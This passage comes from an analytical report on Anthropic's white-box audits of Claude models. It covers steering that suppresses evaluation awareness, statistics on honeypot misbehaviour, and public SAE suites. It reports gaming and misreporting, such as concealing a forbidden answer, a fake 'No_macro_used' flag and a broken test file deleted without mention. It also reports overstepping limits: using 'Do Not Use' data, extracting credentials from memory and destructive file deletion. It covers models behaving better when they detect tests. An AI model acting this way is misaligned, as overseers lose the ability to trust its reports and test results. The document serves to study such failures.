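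In this case, the unsteered model refused without mentioning a test. This is the audit's most direct evidence that unstated awareness can affect behaviour, although it is a single transcript. Anthropic also notes that the steered model deleted the files without discussing the decision, which is unusual when models misbehave without steering. The steering may have made it carry out every available action, or reason less well.

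The effect was much smaller on two other tests. In 50 research sabotage scenarios, the unsteered model always mentioned being tested and never misbehaved. Inhibiting a direction produced one or a few misaligned actions, depending on the direction. On the financial crimes test, the model mentioned being tested only 10% of the time, and inhibiting the directions produced no misaligned actions.

The team repeated the experiment on an earlier snapshot, which mentioned tests less often and already misbehaved occasionally. Inhibition affected this snapshot more than the final model, and it sometimes took more misaligned actions on the honeypots than Claude Sonnet 4 did. Anthropic concludes that later training also improved the model in ways that don't depend on recognising tests. This is plausible, because test awareness alone would not explain why the final model misbehaved less with the same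 directions inhibited.

Finally, the researchers steered the model during 50 longer conversations with the automated auditor, using a lower strength to keep its replies coherent. Inhibiting the "fake or suspicious content" feature or the fictional-versus-real direction increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the largest effects clearly exceeded those of random features. In one conversation, the model was training a content filter and had access to user data marked "Do Not Use". It normally left the data alone, but when the "fake" feature was inhibited, it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules.

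In most of the extra misbehaviour in these conversations, the model complied with harmful instructions or went along with the scenario. It did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the results do not suggest that the model is "secretly misaligned".

### Is the steered model still safer than Claude Sonnet 4?

Anthropic is somewhat reassured that, even with the most effective direction inhibited, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 8–9% of honeypot scenarios, compared with about 11% for Claude Sonnet 4 without steering. With only 100 scenarios, this difference is too small to show which model is safer.

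A 95% interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit a result reasonably well. For a rate p in n scenarios, one standard formula (the Wilson interval) is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Model on the honeypots | Misaligned actions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unsteered | 0 of 100 | 0–3.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5, most effective direction inhibited | 9 of 100 | 4.8–16.2% |
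| Sonnet 4, unsteered | 11 of 100 | 6.3–18.6% |

The intervals for 9 and 11 overlap almost completely, though overlap alone doesn't always rule out a real difference. Sonnet 4's rate is 2 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval for the difference from about −6 to +10, so the steered model could easily be the worse of the two.

Both models faced the same scenarios, which can make a comparison more precise, but it wouldn't help enough here. The strongest evidence for a difference would be if Sonnet 4 misbehaved in all nine scenarios where the steered Sonnet 4.5 did, and in two others. Even if the models were equally prone to misbehave, two disagreements would both favour Sonnet 4.5 a quarter of the time.

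The data support the claim that steering changed behaviour, since the intervals for 0% and 9% do not overlap. But 9% is the highest of 14 results, so luck probably inflated it somewhat. An untested direction or strength might also have had a larger effect, so 9% is not an upper limit.

The research sabotage test provides better evidence that Sonnet 4.5 improved on its predecessor. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of those scenarios, so 50 scenarios are enough to distinguish its rate from one of a few per cent. But before steering, Sonnet 4.5 recognised every scenario as a test, and steering to inhibit that awareness may have removed only part of it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how large the gap would be if the model took the scenarios to be real.

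### Other explanations for the effect

Anthropic chose the steering strengths "ad hoc", looking for large effects without incoherent output, and excluded garbled transcripts. Stronger or weaker steering would probably have given a different result, so the 8–9% figure describes the model under one particular intervention.

The random features used as a control matched the SAE features in length, but the four directions from contrasting prompts varied in length, so some of their effect could come from a larger change to the model's activations. Those four also needed a different control, such as a direction from a pair of prompts that differ in something unrelated to testing.

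A later replication suggests that this matters. According to gentic.news, researchers who tried the same approach on the open-weight model GLM-5 found that a direction about shelf placement changed blackmail rates as much as directions about evaluation did. This is a second-hand account of a different model, and the ten random features Anthropic tested produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots. But ten is a small sample, and a meaningful but irrelevant direction may disturb a model in ways that a random one doesn't.

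A direction might combine recognition of tests with something that restrains bad behaviour. Inhibiting it would then make the model behave worse even if recognising tests had no influence on its behaviour. Anthropic raises this possibility but considers it less likely, because the contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad conduct and the SAE features do not appear to encode ethics.

This defence is weakest for the "fake or suspicious content" feature, which makes words such as "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely. Several honeypots involve falsified records or destroyed evidence. Inhibiting the feature could make the model worse at recognising fraud, and so more willing to take part in it, whether or not it suspects a test. The team could check this by asking the steered model to identify fraud in ordinary documents.

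**Stated awareness.** In the longer conversations, the model tended to show more concerning behaviour in settings where it made fewer remarks about testing, though the trend was noisy. Anthropic notes two possible explanations: the model's unstated recognition of a test might lead to both the remarks and the good behaviour, or writing "this is a test" might itself lead the model to behave well. If the second explanation is right, discarding transcripts with such remarks would solve more of the problem.

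The honeypots came from a distribution "very similar" to scenarios that Anthropic had used to train the model, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with this type of scenario. Tim Hua, a researcher who was working on similar steering experiments, argues that developers should not both train and evaluate on synthetic honeypots. He adds that Anthropic stopped doing this for Claude Opus 4.5, and that similar steering then had little effect on misaligned behaviour. This fits the familiarity explanation but doesn't confirm it, because other parts of the training had also changed.

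Even if the effect comes from the model recognising tests, the model may not be trying to fool anyone. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. The team did not trace the mechanism, and the steering results are consistent with both this explanation and more worrying ones.

### Do the features matter without steering?

Steering shows that a direction can affect behaviour, but not how much it does so without steering. To investigate this, the researchers collected ten responses to each of the 100 honeypots and checked whether four of the features predicted what the model did. They used the earlier snapshot because the final model mentioned being tested so often that too few other responses remained for comparison.

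The features were modestly better than chance at separating responses that mentioned a test from those that didn't. This is weak evidence of influence, because the activations included the response itself. A feature may respond to the model's own written statement that it is in a test. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance.

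The team then repeated the analysis using only the prompts, so the features could not be responding to anything the model had written. The predictions were still slightly better than chance, but even weaker than before. Because a prompt produces the same activations every time, this version could compare scenarios but could not explain why responses to the same scenario differed, which effectively reduced the data from 1,000 points to 100.

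A correlation across scenarios could also have another cause, since an especially contrived scenario might both activate the "fake" features strongly and offer less temptation to misbehave. Anthropic reasonably concludes that the features explain a small but nonzero part of the variation in behaviour.

### What the audit changed

Before the audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to be a large improvement over Claude Sonnet 4, with misaligned behaviour more than 50% lower on the automated auditor's main measure. After the audit, Anthropic attributed part of the improvement on certain tests to evaluation awareness and warned that its tests might underestimate the risk of harmful actions in real use. It still judged Sonnet 4.5 to be very likely one of the most trustworthy models yet released.

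A simpler experiment gave a result in the same direction. Anthropic added a filter to reject obviously unrealistic messages from the automated auditor, and evaluation awareness fell by about 25% while misaligned behaviour rose by about 5%. The experiment used no steering, so damage to the model's internals can't explain the change.

When the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify situations as tests or real use, it did about as well as earlier models. Anthropic infers that the model may already have been able to recognise tests near the start of post-training, and that later training made this recognition more prominent in the model's processing.

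Some commentators doubt that awareness was the main reason for the improvement. One argument in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment* is that some tests are indistinguishable from situations the model could meet in real use, so it can't recognise them as tests. A reply on the same page is that a model with hidden harmful aims would misbehave very rarely, so it would usually pass even a realistic test. The first argument is a good reason to give the realistic tests more weight, but passing them doesn't rule out rare misbehaviour.

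Steering the model raised its misalignment score from 0% to 8%, which shows that the 0% depended partly on something the team could suppress. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* describes this as replacing a suspicious 0% with a "more believable 8%". But the 8% is the rate for an altered model on artificial scenarios, at a steering strength chosen to produce visible effects, so it does not estimate how often the released model would misbehave in real use.

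Anthropic soon became more cautious about publishing such scores. Willison quotes its card for Claude Haiku 4.5, released the following month, in which Anthropic withheld full results from the suite of blackmail and similar scenarios because the model so often recognised them as tests. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn concludes more broadly that traditional safety evaluations are now much less informative about how models really behave.

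Anthropic recommends that white-box audits become a standard part of pre-release safety testing for frontier models. The strongest argument for this is that transcripts alone could not show whether unstated awareness affected the model's behaviour. But a standard audit would need a more consistent way to choose steering strengths and to check for damage to the model, which Anthropic acknowledges it does not yet have.

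## What do later system cards report about model internals?

Since the Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic has kept publishing findings about its models' internals, but few include both a rate and a control. The most useful exception concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners. Signs that the model recognised a test appeared in 7.6% of replies in simulated audits, compared with about 0.3% in real coding work. Many of the other findings describe only a few transcripts, and much of the work used early snapshots instead of the final model.

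### The main studies

Between November 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic reported findings about model internals in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. It took a different approach in its later card for Opus 5.

| Model | Question | Method | Version examined | Main result | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Does recognising a test improve behaviour? | Inhibiting test-related directions | Apparently final | Misaligned behaviour rose modestly in audits | Random SAE features had a similar but weaker effect |
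| Opus 4.6 | Same | Same | Apparently final | One of four directions caused a moderate rise | Directions from neutral sentences had much smaller effects |
| Opus 4.6 | How often does training activate test-related features? | SAE features | Training snapshots | About 1 in 1,000 transcripts | None reported |
| Mythos Preview | How often does the model recognise a test? | Activation verbaliser | Early versions | 7.6% of replies in audits | About 0.3% of replies in real coding work |
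| Mythos Preview | Does recognising a test improve behaviour? | Inhibiting test-related directions | Early version | Misaligned behaviour rose moderately | Directions from neutral sentences |
| Mythos Preview | What leads to destructive actions? | Steering | Earlier version | Positive-emotion directions made them more likely | Negative-emotion directions had the opposite effect |
| Opus 4.8 | Can probes tell audits from real work? | Probes | Earlier snapshot | About 30% of the most realistic audits scored no higher than the median real session | Real coding sessions |
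| Opus 4.8 | Does recognising a test improve behaviour? | Inhibiting test-related directions | Earlier snapshot | Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, but output quality fell | Directions from neutral sentences mostly had weaker effects of the same kind |
| Opus 4.8 | Does the model consider a grader without saying so? | Activation verbaliser | Many points in training | About 5% of training episodes | None reported |
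| Opus 5 | What lies behind concerning transcripts? | An AI investigator reading verbaliser output | Largely an early snapshot | Six themes and three examples | None reported |

Anthropic also examined Opus 4.7, which came out between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had roughly similar probe results.

### How often did Mythos Preview recognise a test?

Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in transcripts from its automated auditor, after removing scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. The team applied an activation verbaliser just before each of the model's replies, where the model often stores information about what it will write next. A grader checked whether the verbaliser's description suggested an evaluation, and the team also checked whether the reply itself mentioned one.

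Of the replies, 83.0% showed no sign of awareness of being tested, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed awareness, mostly without mentioning it in the text. As a control, the team examined 465 transcripts of staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Of about 2,700 replies in those transcripts, seven showed unstated awareness and none mentioned a test.

The 95% Wilson interval for seven cases in 2,700 is about 0.1–0.5%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because replies in the same transcript are not independent, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 0.3% and 7.6%.

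The subject matter is a more plausible explanation. In one audit, the model played a shopping assistant for a fictional darknet market and refused to buy weapons-grade uranium. Its written reasoning was about nuclear proliferation, while the verbaliser described a safety evaluation. Almost anyone who read that transcript would suspect a test, but few coding sessions would raise the same suspicion. The verbaliser could therefore have inferred a test from the text even if the model had not.

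Anthropic acknowledges that false signs of awareness could be more common in high-stakes use, so a better control would use real conversations about equally serious subjects. The team could also give the same transcripts to an ordinary language model, which is the usual control for verbalisers.

The rate also depends on the unit counted. Unstated awareness appeared in about 29% of the individual conversations within the audits, and in most investigations counted as a whole. Anthropic notes that some investigations end with a debriefing that discusses evaluation more openly, which may partly explain the highest figure. Reporting only "7.6%" would give readers a very different impression of the experiment than reporting only "most".

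The team also built a probe from prompts that described a situation as a test and prompts that did not. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. Anthropic reasonably has more confidence in the transcripts that both methods flagged, but the weak agreement means at least one of the methods is a poor measure of evaluation awareness.

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used a better-matched comparison, running three probes on real Claude Code sessions and on audits that imitated them. About 30% of the audits based on real sessions scored at or below the median real session, compared with the 50% expected if the probes scored both groups alike. Audits that did not involve Claude Code were easier to distinguish from real sessions.

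The probe scores are a useful measure of how realistic a test is. They don't establish that the model suspected it was being tested, because the probes may respond to some other difference between simulated and real sessions. But a developer could still use the scores to choose more realistic tests.

### Does recognising a test still improve behaviour?

When Anthropic inhibited test-related directions inside Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved in up to 9% of one set of scenarios. Anthropic repeated this kind of experiment on later models and found mostly modest effects.

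Opus 4.5 was the first model after Anthropic stopped training on honeypot scenarios. Inhibiting test-related directions reduced the model's remarks about testing and modestly increased misaligned behaviour in audits. But inhibiting random SAE features had a weaker effect of the same kind, so some of the change probably came from disturbing the model. On tests of sycophancy and of deceiving users, inhibiting random features sometimes changed the scores as much as inhibiting test-related directions did. Inhibiting some test-related directions improved the model's behaviour.

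For the experiments on Opus 4.6, Anthropic built control directions from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. The Sonnet 4.5 audit lacked this control.

Only one of the four test-related directions in Opus 4.6 produced a moderate rise in misaligned behaviour. That direction came from contrasting an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with one having an ordinary conversation. The rise was mostly in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Misaligned behaviour stayed near zero on the blackmail, research sabotage and financial crimes tests.

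Anthropic offers two interpretations of the steering results. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in real situations than the audits suggest. Or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects suspicious requests, in which case the same caution would apply in real use. The results fit both interpretations, but only the first would be a reason to distrust the audit scores.

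The results for an early version of Mythos Preview were similar. Anthropic inhibited three directions and saw moderate increases in misaligned behaviour, mostly in cooperation with misuse. The steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

The Opus 4.8 results are the hardest to interpret. Inhibiting the three directions increased deception, cooperation with misuse and important omissions. In the scenarios with the largest increases, the model often identified a concern in its reasoning and then ignored it in its reply. Anthropic tentatively concludes that evaluation awareness makes the model modestly more honest and thorough.

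But the steering also made the model's output worse, which could produce the same pattern, because a model that has trouble carrying its reasoning into its reply will leave out important points whether or not it suspects a test. The control directions usually had smaller effects, which is some evidence that the test-related directions did something specific. However, one control direction reduced remarks about testing roughly as much as the test-related directions did, and Anthropic excluded another from its comparison of output quality because its output was so poor.

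For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic set the steering strength at 0.1 because it was roughly the highest value that kept strange output negligible. That value was too high for Opus 4.8, so a strength chosen for one model can't simply be reused on the next, and comparisons of effect size between models are unreliable. Repeating the Opus 4.8 experiment at a lower strength would show whether any of the rise in misaligned behaviour remains once the output is back to normal.

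### Why did Mythos Preview take destructive actions?

Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions while programming, such as deleting files without being asked or overwriting another developer's work. Anthropic collected examples from Claude Code sessions, cut each transcript just before the destructive action, and had the model continue it many times.

The team then steered the model with directions for emotions and personality traits. They derived each emotion direction from activations recorded while the model processed stories about characters who felt that emotion. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less before acting and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect.

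These opposite effects are strong evidence that the meaning of the directions mattered, because general damage to the model would be unlikely to reduce destructive actions with one group of directions and increase them with another. The team found the same pattern without steering. On average, positive-emotion directions were more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought in similar transcripts, while directions for negative emotions and carefulness were less active.

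Anthropic suggests that positive emotion leads the model to act immediately, while negative emotion leads it to deliberate first. This explanation is plausible, since deliberation generally made destructive actions less likely, and it doesn't require the model to feel anything. The team used an earlier version in which the problem was more pronounced, so the results explain a tendency that Anthropic believes is much weaker in the final model.

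**The same feature can have two effects.** In one session, a user asked the model to submit a signed code change, but the model lacked the credentials. When the user insisted that it had done this before, the model searched the system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from a running program's memory. A feature for unsafe or risky code was active during the search.

Steering experiments showed a complicated relationship between this feature and the behaviour. When the team inhibited the feature, the model searched for credentials less and worked on the task by ordinary means. When they amplified it, the model also searched less, because it more often declared the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more common, while stronger amplification led mostly to refusals.

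Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and the idea that the action is wrong. A developer who sees the feature active in a transcript can say that the model represented the risk, but cannot tell from this alone whether the feature encouraged or restrained the action. Reporting steering results for only one direction and one strength would hide the difference between these effects.

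The team was less successful at explaining how training had changed these behaviours. It compared the final model with the base model, which had not been through post-training, on transcripts that stopped just before a misaligned action. After post-training, cheating on tasks and doing more than the user had asked became more common, while deception and destructive actions became slightly less common. The team could not link these changes to particular internal representations. In some cases, it learned more by searching the training data for key phrases and commands, which turned up examples that had directly rewarded similar behaviour.

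### Explaining individual outputs

Other findings explain a single odd output. They can't be used to estimate how often such outputs occur, but some are convincing because several methods agree or the cause is known independently.

The best example is what Anthropic calls "answer thrashing" in Opus 4.6. During training, the model repeatedly calculated that a triangle had an area of 24 but kept writing 48. An attribution graph traced the wrong answer to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the question. An activation verbaliser applied to the question also described 48 as the standard answer. The training data independently supported this explanation. It contained an incorrect label, so the model had been rewarded for answering 48.

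In the rigged calculator case, Opus 4.6 reported 491 although the tool had returned 492. Features related to deception first led the researchers to suspect that the model was misleading the user on purpose, but the attribution graph discussed earlier pointed to an unintentional cause. Deception features were also active after the model wrote 491, however, and the verbaliser described its reply as deceptive. Anthropic concludes that the wrong report began as a conflict between the model's own answer and the tool's, and that the model then recognised it as misleading. Looking only at the deception features would have suggested that the model set out to deceive the user, which it probably did not.

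A feature's label can also mislead. In Opus 4.5, Anthropic found a "fraud/deception" feature that responded to descriptions of scams, often ones involving a false identity. It was also active when the model played a human character in a benign exercise. Anthropic worries that training a model to play humans could reinforce representations of deception. The feature may instead represent any assumed identity, and have been labeled too narrowly because its strongest examples happened to be scams.

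A finding from one transcript can still be useful for training. In one test, Opus 4.5 received search results with invented scandals about Anthropic and answered without mentioning them. The active features included one for ignoring prompt injections (instructions or false content that an attacker hides in material the model reads) and one for "holding back one's true thoughts". The team found the same combination in an unspecified number of other training transcripts. Training against prompt injections seems to have taught the model not to mention them, and the model seems to have represented this as concealment. Anthropic says this calls for more research into its training methods.

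For Mythos Preview, Anthropic investigated two rare cases in which an early version concealed something it had done. In one, Anthropic had told the model not to read database records containing the answer to its task. The model wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer by accident. It then submitted that answer with a widened margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious.

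The concealment was already visible in the model's written reasoning, so the internal evidence mainly helped assess whether the model had searched for the answer on purpose. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the search, but features related to cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared. This supports the view that it had not, although an SAE can miss features. Anthropic has not observed this kind of concealment in the final version.

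### Unstated reasoning about graders

During training, a scoring system rewards the model for good answers. The model may learn to score well at the expense of the task, and the developer would want to know about this even when the model's text doesn't mention it.

Anthropic describes two such cases in Mythos Preview. In one, the model used macros (small programs inside a document) despite instructions not to. It then added a variable named "No_macro_used", set to "True", which had no function in the code. The verbaliser described this as a signal to potential checkers. In the other case, the model deleted a test file that its changes had broken and did not mention this in its report. The verbaliser's descriptions were about grading at roughly 10% of the words and symbols in the transcript.

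The SAE did not confirm the second finding. It had active features for breaking rules, but none for graders. Anthropic trusts the verbaliser here because its descriptions were so persistent, and suspects that the SAE is too small to have learned the relevant feature. But the instructions for this task described where the model's reward would come from, so the verbaliser could have picked up the idea of grading from the text. The team did not test whether reasoning about a grader affected the model's actions in either case.

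For Opus 4.8, Anthropic tried to measure how often the model reasoned about a grader during training without mentioning grading in its text. It sampled tens of thousands of episodes from throughout training, applied a verbaliser to the activations at fifty random points in each, and used a classifier to flag descriptions of reasoning about a grader. In about 5% of episodes, such reasoning appeared in the activations although neither the instructions nor the model's own text mentioned grading.

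With fifty chances per episode, even a very small error rate adds up. Suppose that one description is enough to count an episode, and that the verbaliser or classifier wrongly reports a grader once in every 1,000 descriptions. If these errors are independent, the share of episodes with at least one false report is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

An error rate of one in a thousand could therefore explain the whole finding. The true rate could also be higher than 5%, because the team examined only a small fraction of each transcript. Anthropic considers both kinds of error and says other early experiments give it some confidence that the verbaliser is not simply inventing the signs, but it does not trust the method to give precise rates.

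To settle this, the team could run the same procedure on text that is very unlikely to contain reasoning about a grader, and subtract the rate found there. The Claude Code transcripts served a similar purpose for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reports that about 0.5% of episodes showed signs of trying to exploit the grader, but this figure includes episodes whose instructions referred to grading. Both numbers are averages over training and may not describe the released model.

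The same problem affects an earlier result for Opus 4.6. On the blackmail test, Anthropic also examined fifty points per transcript, counted unstated awareness if any one of them suggested an evaluation, and found very high rates. With a false-report rate of 2% per point, about 64% of transcripts would count even if the model never recognised the test. Steering lowered the rate substantially, which suggests that the measure responds to something real, but the absolute rate is hard to interpret.

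### Opus 5: themes without rates

The Opus 5 card has no comparable measurement. Anthropic had a Claude-based investigator read verbaliser output from transcripts already flagged as concerning, most of which came from an early snapshot. The card lists six themes and gives three examples, but reports no frequencies or controls.

Anthropic had tried a similar approach with Opus 4.8, using SAE features and other tools. It instructed that investigator to look for places where the model's internals did not match its stated reasoning. In one transcript, a user asked for a description of an image that wasn't there. The model made up a description and its reasoning never acknowledged the problem, but a "missing attachment" feature was active. This is a good lead because it suggests that the model represented the absence of the image and still made up an answer, rather than failing to notice that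 the image was missing.

An investigation of this kind can find problems that nobody thought to measure and suggest explanations to test. It can't show how often these problems occur, because the transcripts were chosen for being concerning. Suppose that descriptions of a grader appear in 60 of 100 flagged transcripts. If they also appear in 55 of 100 ordinary ones, they are almost no help in explaining why the flagged transcripts went wrong. Readers need both numbers to tell whether a theme is associated with bad behaviour or is common in the verbaliser's output generally.

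The investigator may also read ambiguous descriptions as sinister if it knows that every transcript is suspicious. Mixing in unlabeled ordinary transcripts would reduce this risk and supply the missing comparison.

The Opus 5 card puts white-box analyses under the heading "Reliability of this assessment", whereas the cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 had a separate section for them. The most likely reason for the move is that Anthropic now uses findings about internals mainly to check its behavioural tests. If a model recognises tests or reasons about graders without saying so, its good scores may not carry over to real use. This placement is sensible, but a reliability check needs rates and controls even more than a collection of case studies does, because readers want to know how far to adjust the scores.

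### Comparing Anthropic with other developers

Anthropic is harder to compare with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the leading developers of open-weight models. The scorecards discussed earlier don't score interpretability findings.

A developer may have studied model internals even if its release document reports no findings about them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, has published work on sparse autoencoders and model diffing separately from any model card. A customer can't assume that this work applies to the Gemini model they are using. A fair comparison would therefore record whether a developer reports findings about the released model in its card, links to separate research on that model, or has published only general research on methods.

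It would also have to exclude tests that look only at a model's written reasoning, because these are behavioural evaluations. Anthropic ran one such set, which OpenAI hosts, on Opus 4.8. The tests measure how often the model's reasoning on maths and physics questions mentions a known route to the answer. A high score suggests that people can monitor the reasoning.

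## What can be released with the weights so that others can examine the model?

A developer can release trained SAEs, feature labels, probes, test prompts, code and training snapshots along with a model's weights. Outsiders can then rerun a reported finding and look for new ones. Google and Alibaba's Qwen Team have released large collections of SAEs for models that anyone can download. These tools often still work on a lightly modified copy of the model, but less reliably after heavy retraining or coarse rounding of the weights. Outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's findings about Claude's internals, because they have neither the weights nor the activations.

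### What a suite of SAEs contains

An SAE works on activations from one place in a network, so covering a whole model takes many SAEs. For each *token* (a word or piece of a word), a transformer passes a list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer adds to it twice, first through attention and then through a block called the MLP, which processes each token separately.

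In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained separate SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after both. The SAEs cover every layer of Google's 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and three layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. Their dictionaries range from about 16,000 to a million features. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions that differ only in how many features are active at once. Together they have more than 30 million features, though many probably overlap.

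A feature's number is not enough to identify it. If the film developer reports that "feature 812" tracks *Harbour Lights*, readers also need to know the layer, the place within the layer and the exact SAE, because feature 812 in another SAE will be a different feature.

### The quality figures

Lieberum and colleagues report three figures for their SAEs. *L0* is the average number of features active on a token. The *fraction of variance unexplained* is 1 minus the explained variance defined earlier. The third, which they treat as the main measure of accuracy, is the increase in *loss* when they replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and run the rest of the model. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If loss rises by 0.1, that probability falls by about 10% on a typical token, since e^−0.1 ≈ 0.905.

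These figures are hard to interpret separately, because an SAE can usually reconstruct more accurately by using more features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives new measurements for 44 published SAEs. At layer 6 of the smaller Gemma 2 model, a dictionary of 16,000 features left 23% of the variance unexplained with 38 features active, and 19% with 76 active. A dictionary four times as large, with 118 active, left 12%.

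A few very large activations can also make an SAE look better than it is. If one of a layer's activations accounts for 980 units of variance and all the others account for 20, an SAE that reproduces the large one perfectly but misses half the variance in the others leaves only 10 of 1,000 units, or 1%, unexplained. The new measurements therefore include a separate "content" error next to the total. For the three Gemma SAEs above, the content error is only about 6% higher than the total, so this problem hardly affects them.

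The figures also depend on the text used to measure them. The Gemma Scope SAEs did best on formulaic maths problems and worst on multilingual parliamentary proceedings, probably because their training text was mostly English. A developer whose model is used in several languages should report the figures for each language.

### Which suites exist

| Suite | Maker | Models covered | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
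| Gemma Scope (2024) | The model's developer | Gemma 2, three sizes | SAEs at three places per layer; one set of transcoders |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Outside researchers | Llama 3.1 8B | SAEs and transcoders, every layer |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | The model's developer | Gemma 3, five sizes, base and chat versions | SAEs and transcoders for every layer; dictionaries that span several layers |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | The model's developer | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, mostly base versions | Residual-stream SAEs, every layer |
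| Natural language autoencoders (2026) | Anthropic researchers, who are outsiders here | One Qwen, one Llama and two Gemma models | A verbaliser and a reconstructor for one layer of each |

*Gemma Scope 2* covers the chat versions that most people use. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) started with SAEs for each base model, then trained them further on conversations in which the chat model wrote the replies. Some of the new dictionaries span several layers, for use in attribution graphs.

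The Qwen Team trained its SAEs on base models, except for Qwen3.5-27B. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3. Its team trained them on FineWeb-Edu, a public text collection. Google and the Qwen Team used private data, so outsiders can use their SAEs but can't repeat the training.

Other details are sometimes missing too. The Qwen Team excluded unusually large activations from training but, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, did not specify the threshold. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) examined public SAEs for Pythia, a family of small research models from the nonprofit EleutherAI. Two of EleutherAI's releases list 8.2 billion training tokens, but a third gives no figure. The configuration file for another public release lists 120,000 training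 steps with 16,384 activations each, or 1.97 billion in total, which matches the 2 billion tokens stated elsewhere in its documentation. Publishing such a file takes no extra work and lets readers check the description.

A finding from a public suite can be easy to check. In *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the active features, found a strong one for Chinese, and suppressed it. The reply then stayed in English. Anyone can load the model and the SAE, suppress the same feature on 500 other prompts, and count how often the replies stay in English. They can also suppress an unrelated feature of equal strength as a control.

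Anthropic had a similar problem with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied to English questions in other languages. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that verbaliser output helped its researchers find the training data responsible. This result is more useful than Qwen's because it identifies a cause the developer can remove, but outsiders can't verify it.

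### What a suite costs

Suppose a model has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, and each SAE has 65,536 features. An SAE needs one weight for every pair of activation and feature to calculate the feature strengths, and as many again to rebuild the activations:

2 × 4,096 × 65,536 ≈ 537 million weights

At 537 million weights per SAE, one SAE for each of 32 layers comes to about 17.2 billion weights, about twice as many as in an 8-billion-parameter model. The Qwen Team's suite for Qwen3.5-9B has these dimensions and comes in two sparsity levels, so it totals about 34 billion weights, or 69 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Adding SAEs for the attention and MLP outputs would roughly triple the size.

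Training needs far more storage. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on 8 billion tokens and saved the activations at four bytes per number. For our example, this comes to 131 terabytes per layer, or 4.2 petabytes for all 32 layers. They found that keeping the activations on disk for weeks was still much cheaper than recomputing them.

Training the 32 SAEs takes a modest amount of computing for a developer. At a common estimate of six operations per weight per token, it takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, plus a smaller amount for running the model. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10²³, roughly 600 times as much. Gemma Scope used far more computing because it has so many SAEs. It took over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020.

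A university group would find even the smaller figure harder to afford than a developer would, which is a good reason for developers to do this work themselves. Outsiders can save money by adapting an SAE from a small model as the starting point for training one on a larger model. This made some training runs 50% cheaper in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025).

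A developer can also provide SAEs for fewer layers. For features related to behavioural traits, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the residual-stream SAEs trained on a subset of layers. In our example, SAEs for four layers would have 2.1 billion weights instead of 17.2 billion.

Activation verbalisers are much larger. For Llama 3.3 70B, kitft's *NLA Models* on Hugging Face lists a verbaliser with 71 billion parameters and a reconstructor with 47 billion. Together they are larger than the model, and they cover one layer.

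### Probes, prompts, labels and snapshots

**Probes** are very easy to publish because they are small. A linear probe for the same model has 4,097 numbers. The developer should include the labelled examples used to train it, so that readers can check them for flaws. A customer who modifies the model can also use the examples to retrain the probe.

**Prompts and code** matter most for steering experiments. The results of the Sonnet 4.5 audit depended on steering strengths that Anthropic had chosen by trial, so to repeat such an experiment, another team would need the exact prompts, directions, positions and strengths, as well as the control directions. The code should also run as published. The Hugging Face page for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* has a short example that loads an SAE, but users have to fill in the release and SAE names themselves.

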